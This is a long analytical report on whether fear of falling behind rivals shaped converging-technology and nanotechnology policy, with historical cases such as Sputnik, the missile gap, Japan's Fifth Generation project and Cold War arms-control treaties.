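The report tells a story about a brain implant that gives its users access to databases. The implant passes its safety tests and sells well. After two years it turns out that 5% of implants never work, another 5% of users lose access within three months, and half of the rest have to stop what they are doing and concentrate to use it. A few users suffer brain damage. Meanwhile a voice-operated wristband offers the same services, and the implant fails commercially. The story is invented, so it is not evidence about real implants. It challenges an assumption shared by enthusiasts and critics that everyone will need an enhancement once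 some people have it, which is the fear of falling behind applied to individuals.

The group wanted social research to run alongside the laboratory work from the start. It asked for a permanent observatory to monitor convergence research around the world, and for ethical reviews of EU research proposals to cover the social effects of converging technologies. It justified these measures partly on economic grounds, arguing that if scientists and officials considered public concerns early, researchers and investors could work "without fear of finding their work over-regulated or rejected".

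The group used competitiveness as an argument for more scrutiny, even though Brussels had set it up partly out of concern for competitiveness. This is evidence against the constraint claim, but the scrutiny would have cost companies little. Only seven members mainly represented the natural sciences and engineering, so few would have borne the cost of stricter measures. The group's composition may also explain why the report asks for so much social research.

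The Commission's own documents are closer to the American ones. In May 2004 a press text, *Creating new knowledge in nanotechnology* (Times Higher Education, 2004), announced a strategy to help Europe become "world leader" in the field. That September the member states' ministers endorsed the strategy and stressed industrial competitiveness (Times Higher Education, 2004). The action plan that followed (European Commission, 2005) also promised to address risks to health, workers, consumers and the environment "at the earliest possible stage". European officials evidently saw no contradiction between wanting to lead and wanting early safety work.

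Like the United States, the EU set up no major funding line for converging technologies between 2002 and 2007. The Commission did add "converging" to the name of its nanotechnology unit and paid for a few small projects. One looked for ways convergence could help older people stay active. A workshop on links between brains and machines concluded that the technology might help some severely impaired patients but had nothing to offer the ageing population at large.

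### Canada, Germany and Japan

Canada's National Research Council published a foresight study on convergence in June 2003, a year before the European group reported. The study called its version "Bio-Systemics Synthesis" and added ecological science to the four NBIC fields. Its goals were health, the integrity of ecosystems and food supplies, and the control of disease. The study adapted the American plan to suit a country with a large farming and resource economy. It also helped the European group treat that plan as one version among several.

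In November 2004 Susanne Giesecke, writing in the newsletter of the technology consultancy VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, asked in her title whether Germany was sleeping through the convergence of advanced technologies. As Nordmann quotes the article, she feared that American visions of optimising human beings would spread to a country without a policy of its own, that Germans would reject them, and that the useful opportunities would then be lost too. She too wanted more deliberation, and called for a broad public debate to work out a policy that suited German values rather than for copying the United States.

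The German technology assessors Coenen, Rader and Fleischer were critical of the NBIC group in their 2004 conference report, *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, but thought it unwise to build a European approach only in opposition to one American initiative. Such an approach would still let the United States set Europe's agenda.

Japan hardly debated converging technologies. Ito (2007), in *Trends in Policies for Promoting Converging Technologies Expected to Bring Innovation*, wrote for the government's science policy institute that there had been "no particular discussion" of them in Japan and that no national policy existed. Ito emphasised the way Japanese institutions were organised. Universities, firms and ministries worked in strong vertical lines within each field, so few people had a reason to promote something that crossed all of them. Complacency is a poor explanation, because Japan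 had raised its nanotechnology budget faster than the United States in 2001. The nearest equivalent to a convergence programme was a scheme from 2005 that coordinated ministries' projects on electronic tags, robots and the use of nanotechnology in medicine.

Ito cited a RAND study of how well 29 countries could put 16 new technologies to use, which placed Japan in the top group with the United States, Germany, South Korea and others. But she warned that South Korea, China and India were developing quickly and that Japan might lose its position within ten years. She proposed workshops and a joint platform for the four fields, and saw no need to copy American or European policies.

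She also tried to measure who led in convergence and found only 452 papers, of which about 2% might concern all four fields. American authors had written 46% of the 452, but the sample was too small and too dependent on her search terms to show that anyone was far behind.

The same worry about rivals led to an American proposal centred on human performance, a European one centred on social needs, a Canadian one centred on ecology and health, a German call for debate, and very little in Japan. That worry may explain why officials and experts wanted something done about convergence, but their proposals depended much more on who took part in drafting them and on what the country already did well.

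Some advocates did use the fear to argue against a distinctive European approach. James Hughes, the American director of the World Transhumanist Association, was one of four experts interviewed for *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues 2006), a study for the European Parliament. He argued that if Asia's emerging economies embraced the technologies, Europe would soon have to follow and could not limit itself to changing society without changing people. Hughes was offering the constraint claim as advice. Other experts in the study thought that Europe could choose its own path, and the chair of the Parliament's workshop concluded that the public should have more say. This was only a mild test of the claim, since Hughes's Asian competitors were hypothetical.

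### Altmann and military nanotechnology

The European group was firmest on military research. It recommended keeping European work on convergence strictly separate from military ambitions and warned that battlefield uses could start a "highly unstructured and non-negotiable arms race". It reasoned that nobody would know what the new weapons could do, so each side would have to assume the worst. Such ignorance would worsen the security dilemma between them. The group wanted to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, limit military robots before armies deployed them, and reach international agreements on altering soldiers' bodies for non-medical reasons.

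Jürgen Altmann, the Dortmund physicist who had argued that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down safely, went further at a London meeting on the European report. According to *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA*, a post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, he believed the United States was in an arms race against itself, spending money that could have made its economy more competitive or met the real threats to both continents by simpler means.

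The charge is less paradoxical than it sounds. An army that develops a new weapon has to consider that others may copy it, which gives it a reason to develop a defence and a better weapon. A country far ahead of all others can continue this way for years, responding only to its own inventions. Fear of falling behind would then be strongest in the leading country's laboratories. But the only source for the remark is a short summary by another speaker at the meeting, which does not give Altmann's evidence that no rival was close.

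In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann favoured preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before anyone has deployed a weapon and acquired an interest in keeping it. He proposed a general ban on very small mobile robots, with few exceptions, and a moratorium of about ten years on implants and other changes to the body that have no medical purpose. He also wanted states to uphold the existing bans on chemical and biological weapons. These measures would bind rivals as well as the United States.

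According to the NBIC report, an "overwhelming US technological advantage" could be expected to make war less likely. Anyone who believes this will see an equal limit on all sides as a loss, because it removes the advantage that keeps the peace. The main reply came from people who disagreed with this premise. ETC Group quoted the claim in *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003) and answered that larger arsenals have historically raised tensions.

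A further practical objection is that inspection would be difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a robot the size of an insect is easy to hide, and much of the research has both civilian and military uses. According to the European report, for example, particles that carry medicine into the brain could also carry incapacitating or lethal agents. Altmann accepted that inspection would have to be intrusive.

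No government has negotiated a treaty on military nanotechnology. This is weak evidence about fear, since proposals from individual scholars rarely become treaties, and in 2005 the American planners were mostly confident of their lead. At the same London meeting, a Commission official, Elie Faroult, noted with satisfaction that the EU was ahead of the United States in most civil research spending, then said that the real competitor for both was China.

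### The call for a moratorium

ETC Group began calling for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles in mid-2002, and in 2003 it also proposed a United Nations convention with the power to evaluate new technologies and accept or reject them. The moratorium was the stricter measure in the short run, and officials discussed it. In March 2004 the Commission brought 17 experts to Brussels to map the risks of nanotechnology. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists a moratorium among the five policy options raised there, along with doing nothing, voluntary measures and new rules specific to the field.

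The European Commission rejected a moratorium two months later. *Towards a European strategy for nanotechnology* (2004) argued that a moratorium would deny society the benefits of the technology and could drive research to places without rules, where nobody could monitor it or intervene. Like a fear of falling behind, the second argument assumes that other countries would continue the research. But the harm it describes is a loss of oversight, and a government could accept the argument without caring which country led.

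In a July 2004 report commissioned by the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering also saw no case for a general moratorium. But they recommended banning the release of free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean up polluted soil, until researchers knew more about the effects. They singled out this use because exposure would be high and the benefit was unproven.

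ETC Group claimed some success. Its release *Nanotech* (2004) stated that governments on both sides of the Atlantic were "reluctantly and belatedly conceding" that existing rules might be inadequate. ETC Group was assessing its own campaign, but the Commission's promises of early safety work are consistent with this claim.

Governments also failed to agree on a much weaker measure. In June 2004 officials from many countries met to discuss responsible development, and the EU's representatives proposed an international code of good conduct for research. Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, reports that participants received the proposal with reserve. They suggested that they should first agree on common terms, including a definition of "human dignity", and that a duty to share knowledge about risks had to be balanced against intellectual property. Commercial secrecy is a competitive motive,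 though it concerns firms at least as much as nations. In 2008 the European Commission went ahead with its own voluntary code.

### American and European rules

Both the United States and the EU at first relied on laws written for ordinary chemicals to regulate nanomaterials. The European expert group had pointed out the problem with this in 2004. Regulators looked at a substance's composition and quantity, and often only at firms that made several tonnes a year, but a nanoparticle can behave differently from a larger grain of the same substance and have effects in tiny amounts.

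In 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale form of a chemical already on its list was not a new chemical if the molecules were the same. A maker of nanoscale titanium dioxide therefore did not have to notify the agency before starting production, while a maker of carbon nanotubes generally did. In the same year the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they handled. By December, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and the agency estimated that this left out about 90% of the materials likely to be on the market. In 2017 the EPA made a one-time report compulsory, which filled part of that gap.

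A similar British scheme ran from 2006 to 2008 and attracted about a dozen submissions. British firms were in a different competitive position but responded in much the same way, probably because reporting took work and brought them no benefit.

From 2009 the EU added rules specific to nanomaterials. In April of that year the European Parliament rejected the Commission's view that existing law covered nanomaterials in principle. The EU's cosmetics regulation, adopted in November 2009 and in force since July 2013, requires a company to notify the Commission six months before it sells most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. The notification must include the particle size, the expected quantity and safety data. The company must also print the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name on the label. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on nanomaterials in cosmetics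 in 2014, but it is not binding and requires no such label. Since 2020 the EU's general chemicals law has also required specific data on nanomaterials.

The American NNI reports that the share of its budget spent on research into environmental, health and safety effects rose from about 3% in the mid-2000s to about 5% in 2010, while foreign spending was growing quickly. The share later fell, to about 1% for responsible development in the request for 2026, when the whole budget was shrinking in real terms. Agencies decide for themselves what counts as safety research, so differences of a percentage point or two may reflect labelling.

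If fear of rivals made rules looser, the EU should have had looser rules than the United States. EU officials believed that Europe was poor at turning science into products, while most American business leaders in the field thought their country led. Yet the EU wrote the stricter rules for cosmetics. This is evidence against a simple form of the constraint claim, but it is weaker than it looks, because cosmetics have little strategic importance and the regulation binds every company that sells in the EU, including American ones. It therefore did not put European firms at a disadvantage in their home market, as a moratorium on making nanoparticles would have.

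Legal tradition explains more of the difference, because regulators on each side treated nanomaterials much as they treated other products. The EU had required labels on genetically modified food since 1997, before any of these programmes existed, and the United States had not. European cosmetics law already used lists of permitted sunscreen filters, preservatives and colourings, so a duty to notify nanomaterials was a modest addition. American chemicals law required the EPA to justify most demands for tests.

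National differences inside the EU also count against rivalry as an explanation. Since 2013, France has required companies to declare each year any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in amounts of 100 grams or more. Germany and Britain shared France's market and had much the same foreign competitors, but neither set up such a register.

Public opinion probably mattered too, although less than the stereotype of a technophobic Europe suggests. The sociologist George Gaskell told the London meeting that in surveys from 2002, 50% of Americans but only 29% of Europeans expected nanotechnology to have good effects. The shares expecting harm were almost the same, at 4% and 6%. Most of the difference came from Europeans who said they did not know enough to judge. Undecided people are more likely to want information than a ban, so their views fit a labelling rule better than a moratorium.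 Gaskell argued that people judged each technology by its benefits and risks and by how far they trusted the regulators. Europeans strongly favoured computers and strongly opposed nuclear power, although governments had treated both as matters of international competition.

Rivalry is most plausible as an explanation for why no major government halted production of nanoparticles, a result that hardly varied between countries. But officials also had other reasons to refuse a halt, because in 2004 they had little evidence of serious harm and many researchers and firms already depended on the work. Every country in the comparison had competitors, so it cannot show what a government without any would have decided.

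## Historical cases: Sputnik, the missile gap and Japan's computer programme

Nanotechnology programmes grew over many years and for many reasons, so it is hard to say what fear contributed. A sudden alarm is easier to study because historians can compare what people wanted before it with what they got afterwards, and can sometimes consult the rival's records, which have since been opened. Three famous examples are the Soviet satellite of 1957, the Soviet missile lead that many Americans believed in over the next few years, and Japan's 1982 plan for a new kind of computer.

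### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and, according to NASA, carried no scientific instruments. Sputnik 2, launched a month later, weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. The weight worried military planners, because a rocket that can lift that much into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. Soviet engineers had tested their first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that August.

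President Eisenhower called in his defence and science officials almost immediately after Sputnik's launch. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, they discussed growing competition in high technology and did not regard the satellite as a great scientific advance. The public was more alarmed. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, remembered people worrying in the streets that "we're behind".

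In a 1983 interview with the Senate Historical Office, McClure gave an unusually frank account of how the alarm became law. For years, Senate bills for federal aid to schools had died in the House. Their advocates mainly wanted money for buildings and teachers' salaries. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the taxes and to federal control, and disputes over racial discrimination and Catholic schools ended whatever chance the bills still had. Shortly after Sputnik, McClure wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. The staff then asked the scientific societies, the engineers and the language teachers what they wanted, and had a bill by January 1958.

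At the hearings the committee relied on witnesses such as Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb, whom nobody could accuse of socialism. McClure came up with the title, the National Defense Education Act. He thought it was horrible, since education is not meant to defend the country, but he saw that the title would be hard to attack.

This is good evidence for the coalition claim, though the coalition was mostly in place already. The scientists, teachers and senators had wanted federal money before October 1957. The alarm weakened their opponents, but it also changed what the supporters could get. Instead of the general money for buildings and salaries that they had sought for a decade, the act paid for teaching in science, mathematics and languages, and, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*, for low-interest student loans and several thousand graduate fellowships.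 McClure gave his account 25 years after the event and made himself its hero, but the failed bills of the 1950s are a matter of record.

After Sputnik, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in February 1958. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on space and missiles. According to NASA, Eisenhower was at first unenthusiastic about a civilian space agency, but he signed the law creating NASA in July, and the agency opened on 1 October. The law left military space work with the Defense Department, according to *50 Years Ago*, an article on Space.com. Funding for the National Science Foundation tripled, and by 1968 it was a dozen times its pre-Sputnik level.

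The constraint claim has weaker support. The alarm produced at least one extra rule, because a Republican staff member added a loyalty oath to the education bill at the last minute. McClure thought he did it to impress Barry Goldwater, the senator about to become his boss. Harvard, Yale and Columbia protested. The oath concerned the politics of grant recipients, not the safety of any technology, but it does show a frightened legislature adding conditions to its funding.

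Nuclear testing is the more important example. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Eisenhower responded to the shock of Sputnik by giving scientists a larger role in the White House, and those scientists then gave him the technical case for stopping nuclear tests. In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, he offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet tests continued for a few days after the talks began, as he complained in a statement that November, but the moratorium took hold and lasted almost three years. Worry about the Soviet Union did not prevent it, though other pressures were also strong. The Soviet government had announced its own halt in March, and people around the world feared radioactive fallout.

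The Soviet lead was real but narrow. The rocket that launched Sputnik made a poor weapon because it was unwieldy and needed so much ground equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe predicted that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of that year.

### The missile gap

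Fear of a missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times, and American analysts later forecast a fleet of 500 by 1961. Economists at the CIA then showed that Soviet factories could not build that many. People who were sure that the Soviet Union wanted the means to attack concluded that it must be putting its effort into missiles instead, and they kept the figure of 500. The journalist Fred Kaplan gave this account of their reasoning in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

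The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears of a missile gap. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories turned them out like sausages. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the number of missiles was not so important and that the important thing "was that Americans believed in our power."

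In 1957, a commission appointed by Eisenhower feared a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate. It expected the danger to be greatest around 1961.

Analysts had little evidence for or against a missile gap, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Politicians then compared that figure with the number the United States planned to build. A country's capacity is nearly always larger than its plans, so the comparison was biased towards showing a gap. The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The intelligence agencies' September 1961 estimate, which overturned those forecasts, appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

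| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Official joint estimate, June 1961 (individual agencies' figures ran from "a few" to 125) | 50–100 | – |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
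| Historians' later count | 4 | – |

The estimates fell because the evidence improved. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study, the first fully successful Corona satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960 than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes had. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even then, analysts had to prove that there were no missiles in the places nobody had photographed. Air Force officers showed slides of isolated buildings in Siberia and said that any of them might contain an ICBM.

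The September estimate was still several times too high. It was also worrying for Europe, because the agencies were now more confident that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO countries.

Several groups gained from the error. The Air Force built and operated most of the weapons that Congress would buy to close a gap. The Army, which had no long-range nuclear role and so nothing to gain from a larger missile budget, made a low estimate that was nearer the truth. The Democrats gained an issue for the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind. Khrushchev gained some years of influence that his arsenal did not justify. The CIA's success in correcting the figures gave it a role in military analysis, which the armed services had previously kept for themselves.

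It is harder to say who sincerely believed in the missile gap. Day rejects the common story in *Of myths and missiles* that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. But the estimates Kennedy received were too high, and he chose to believe the Air Force's. He later joked on a secretly recorded tape that he was one of the "patriotic and misguided" people who had spread the myth. Gene Poteat, a CIA engineer who had worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1950s, told the Kennedy Library panel that people in private industry really thought the Soviet Union had outgunned them. Their information came from the Air Force, which was also their customer.

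So the coalition behind the missile programme included people who profited from the fear and people who shared it but could not check whether it was justified. Eisenhower knew enough to doubt the gap, but he could not explain why without revealing his spy planes. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* gives the same reason for Richard Nixon's silence as the Republican candidate in 1960.

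By about March 1961 the people in charge understood that any gap was in America's favour, but the government still built 1,000 ICBMs. Tim Naftali, a historian on the panel, recounts that Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many. The answer was political. Nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union started a crash programme and pulled ahead four years later. The belief that the country was already behind had given way to a fear of falling behind in the future, which photographs could not disprove.

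The record on accepting limits is mixed. Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in hope of arms control. This restraint probably prolonged the fear, since the flights were one of the few ways to check whether it was justified. He also kept to the nuclear test moratorium throughout the 1960 campaign.

Khrushchev broke the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his own military. He knew he was behind, which gives some support to the constraint claim. A month later an American official announced in a speech that the United States was ahead and knew it. Naftali believes the speech pushed Khrushchev into the risks that led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, a government that corrects a false belief about who is ahead can create a new danger by frightening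 the side that has been bluffing.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Engineers counted computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips with very many transistors, and the ministry wanted the next generation to reason. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. A useful answer may take millions of these inferences, so the engineers built "parallel inference machines" with many processors working on separate branches of a problem at once. The largest had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

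Americans and Europeans were alarmed because Japanese firms had already won large shares of the markets for cars, televisions and memory chips. Many thought computers would be next. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made this case in their widely read book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) and called for a national response.

| Response | Begun | Who took part | Money |
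|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, a research company in Texas | 1982–83 | About a dozen American computer and chip firms | The members' own |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 | DARPA, universities and defence contractors | About $1 billion planned over ten years |
| Alvey programme | 1983 | British government, firms and universities | £350 million, of which £200 million was public |
| ESPRIT | 1984 | European Community, firms and universities | About 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) over five years, half of it public |
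| SEMATECH | 1987 | American government and 14 chip makers | About $200 million a year, half of it public |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that Japan spent a total of 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, on the project and staffed it with around 100 young engineers. The planned budget for the American military initiative alone was more than twice as large.

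The Japanese project was only one cause of these programmes, so they support the coalition claim less strongly than they appear to. Firms that normally competed did share laboratories, and governments paid part of the cost. But DARPA already wanted a larger computing programme, and Japan gave its director an argument that Congress would understand. The programme's demonstration projects were a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, none of which had much to do with Japanese competition. European officials worried about the American firm IBM at least as much as about Japan. SEMATECH responded to a measurable loss in a different market, memory chips, where Japanese firms had overtaken American ones.

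The project ended in 1992. In remarks preserved by AIST, a Japanese national research institute, one evaluator thought that it had reached its aims but agreed with colleagues that its international impact was smaller than everyone had hoped. The ministry gave the software away, and the evaluator warned that it would not last without continued support.

The project did not lead to a Japanese takeover of the computer industry. Mass-market microprocessors improved so fast that specialised machines lost their advantage, and most AI research moved away from logic programming. Others judged the project more favourably. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the most valuable part because it brought the country's leading experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 newspaper report, writes that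 the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. That is more than Ishikawa's count of staff, so it would have to include people at the participating companies.

Foreign observers had good reason to worry about Japanese industry, but they worried about the wrong project. Japan's strength was manufacturing chips cheaply and well, while the Fifth Generation was an attempt at original research in a field where Japan had no lead. Japan had also said from the start that it would share the results with other countries.

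### The antitrust change of 1984

The response to Japan included a clear case of a government loosening a rule for the sake of competitiveness. American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up markets. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects and judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses. In the early 1980s, firms that wanted to do research together could not be sure which test a court would apply, and they risked triple damages if they lost.

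The National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress passed in October 1984, requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. It also limits a venture's liability to actual losses if the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. The partners still may not use a venture to fix prices or to exchange information on sales and costs that the research does not need. In 1993 Congress extended these rules to joint production.

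The link between rivalry and the change in the law is unusually well documented. Supporters in Congress and industry argued that Japanese firms did research together while American firms feared lawsuits, and the act's stated purposes include encouraging innovation and stimulating trade. MCC's founders supported the act, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed it.

It is less clear how much the old rule had held anyone back. The Justice Department had rarely sued over joint research, and in 1982, two years before the act, it told MCC that it would not challenge the company's formation. The rule was useful in one of the rare cases, which the department settled in 1969. It had accused the big car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would reduce pollution.

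The act therefore gives modest support to the constraint claim. Congress removed a legal risk but added a reporting duty in exchange. The rule it relaxed was also economic, and firms had an obvious financial interest in the change. The case cannot show that legislators would relax a safety rule as easily, because in 1984 there were no safety rules for computers of this kind.

### Why famous alarms are a poor sample

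People remember these alarms because they led to programmes. Alarms that led to none leave little for historians to write about, so nobody knows how many there were. Successful cases alone, however many, cannot show that fear usually brings a coalition together, or what would have happened without it. The United States was working on satellites and missiles before Sputnik, and would presumably have had some kind of space agency in time. The three cases are also not independent. Johnson, Teller and Kennedy appear in more than one of them, and ARPA, a product of the first alarm, ran the main government response to the third.

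Famous mistakes can also give a false idea of which mistakes are common. Wohlstetter (1974), an American strategist, complained that the missile gap had created a myth that the United States always overestimated its rival. By his count, American forecasts had been too low for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. He also noted that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen almost continuously since around 1960. The estimates of 1960 were still wrong, but his argument means that one false alarm is a weak reason to dismiss the next warning.

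The historical record of arms control has the same bias towards events that happened, because the treaties rivals signed are well known and the many proposals that failed are mostly forgotten. The treaties can still show that rivals sometimes accept limits while competing hard, and the negotiating records help to explain why.

### The test ban of 1963

The first large test of this was the attempt to ban all nuclear explosions. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But small underground explosions look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

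The negotiators could not agree on the number of inspections a year. The Americans first wanted 20, later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet side would accept two or three at most. An American mistake made agreement harder. In 1959 Eisenhower's advisers announced that underground tests were harder to identify than scientists had thought, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

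Khrushchev had another reason to refuse inspections. He had spent years pretending that the Soviet Union was ahead, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind may therefore resist the inspections that make limits possible, even when the limits would suit it.

The solution was to ban only the tests that each side could monitor from a distance. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Allowing underground tests also reduced the military drawbacks of the ban. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that the United States could preserve its superiority only by testing in every environment, but they accepted the treaty once the White House had met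 their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Both sides of the test ban debate used the American lead as an argument. Bethe thought a ban would preserve the lead, while Pentagon officials thought the country needed tests to keep it. Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he and his advisers were especially worried about China. McNamara told colleagues that the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one. Fear of new rivals was therefore a reason to accept a limit, the opposite of what the constraint claim predicts, because the treaty might restrain other countries too.

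The Partial Test Ban Treaty was partly aimed at China and France, but neither signed it and it did not restrain them. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. For a country still trying to catch up, a ban on tests would have made the gap permanent. The treaty did end atmospheric tests by its three original signatories, but it also made underground testing routine.

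### The missile treaties of 1972

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and their defences against them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. Neither gave up much, because neither had a defence that could stop a large attack, and each could defeat the other's defence more cheaply by building more missiles. Satellites, which had earlier shown that the missile gap did not exist, made a treaty possible because each side could use them to count the other's launch sites and large radars without sending inspectors.

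The second agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. By then the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, unlike in 1961. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. Many senators disliked the unequal launcher numbers, and Congress asked that any later treaty set equal levels.

The negotiators left out missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets, a technology in which the United States was clearly ahead. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years, so the American advantage disappeared and both sides faced many more warheads. This is the clearest failure of restraint in these cases, and the United States, as the country in the lead, was most responsible for it.

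The United States withdrew from the defence treaty in 2002, after 30 years, because of concern about missiles in countries such as North Korea and Iran. Thielmann (2020), in *Increasing Nuclear Threats through Strategic Missile Defense*, blames inaccurate and alarmist forecasts. In 1998 a commission had warned that several states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years, and none did. Thielmann, a former State Department official who also wrote the Arms Control Association's article on the missile gap, thinks the forecasters repeated the earlier error of treating what a rival could do as what it would do. The case supports a version of the constraint claim, since an exaggerated threat helped to end the treaty's limits. But nobody thought that Iran was ahead, so the fear was of being vulnerable rather than of falling behind.

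### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, went furthest by banning a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unpredictable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Because the United States thought it was giving up little, it accepted a treaty without inspections.

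The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible.

The three conditions that had helped elsewhere were not all met here. The treaty was equal on paper, but nobody could verify it, and the two governments valued the weapons differently. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He visited former American weapons sites in December 1991, found no programme, and moved to the United States the following year. Formal models of arms races explain why such a belief is enough to undo a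 ban, even when both sides would prefer to keep it.

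## Theory: the security dilemma and models of technology races

The suspicion that undermined the ban on biological weapons is an example of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Later writers applied the idea to technologies that had produced few or no weapons, and economists have built mathematical models of similar races.

### McIntosh's argument about the NBIC fields

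McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, asked what would happen if people could use the NBIC fields to redesign their own bodies and minds. He is a political scientist, and he thought a security dilemma, together with the nature of the technologies, made it "virtually certain that attempts at regulation will fail". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The NBIC fields will give large military and economic advantages to those who use them.
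2. States, firms and powerful individuals compete with one another, and no authority above them can make them all keep a promise.
3. None of them can be sure what the others intend to do with the technologies, so each has reason to prepare for the worst.
4. Each therefore matches or exceeds its rivals' programmes, for fear of being left behind.
5. An agreement to stop would need inspection and enforcement, which are technically difficult, and the technologies will in any case spread to small groups that governments cannot control.
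6. Attempts to regulate will therefore fail, and the world will see arms races in human improvement.

His examples are mostly American. DARPA was looking for ways to keep a soldier's mind working for at least 96 hours without sleep, and possibly more than 168. If one army managed this, its rivals would have a strong reason to copy it. McIntosh makes a similar point about temperament. Because "in a world of sheep, the wolves rule", a group that made its members gentler would be vulnerable to groups that had not.

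Rivalry is only one of his reasons for expecting regulation to fail. He also expects that people will want enhancements because they enjoy them, that companies will want to sell them, and that a ban will drive the trade underground, as in the American war on drugs. So if a ban on an enhancement failed, that alone would not show that fear of falling behind was the cause.

### Are the premises true?

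McIntosh's evidence for a large advantage is mostly forecasts. He reproduces the median guesses of participants in the first three NBIC conferences, who expected uninhabited combat vehicles and effective measures against nuclear and biological attack by 2020, and human bodies more resistant to ageing by 2025. The combat vehicles arrived, but no country has an effective defence against a large nuclear attack. The forecasters were also largely people who wanted the programme. McIntosh himself wrote in 2010 that the enhancement technology was not ready for the battlefield and that it barely appeared in published military planning. He also pointed out that early adopters of a technology pay more for it and that later adopters can undermine their gains.

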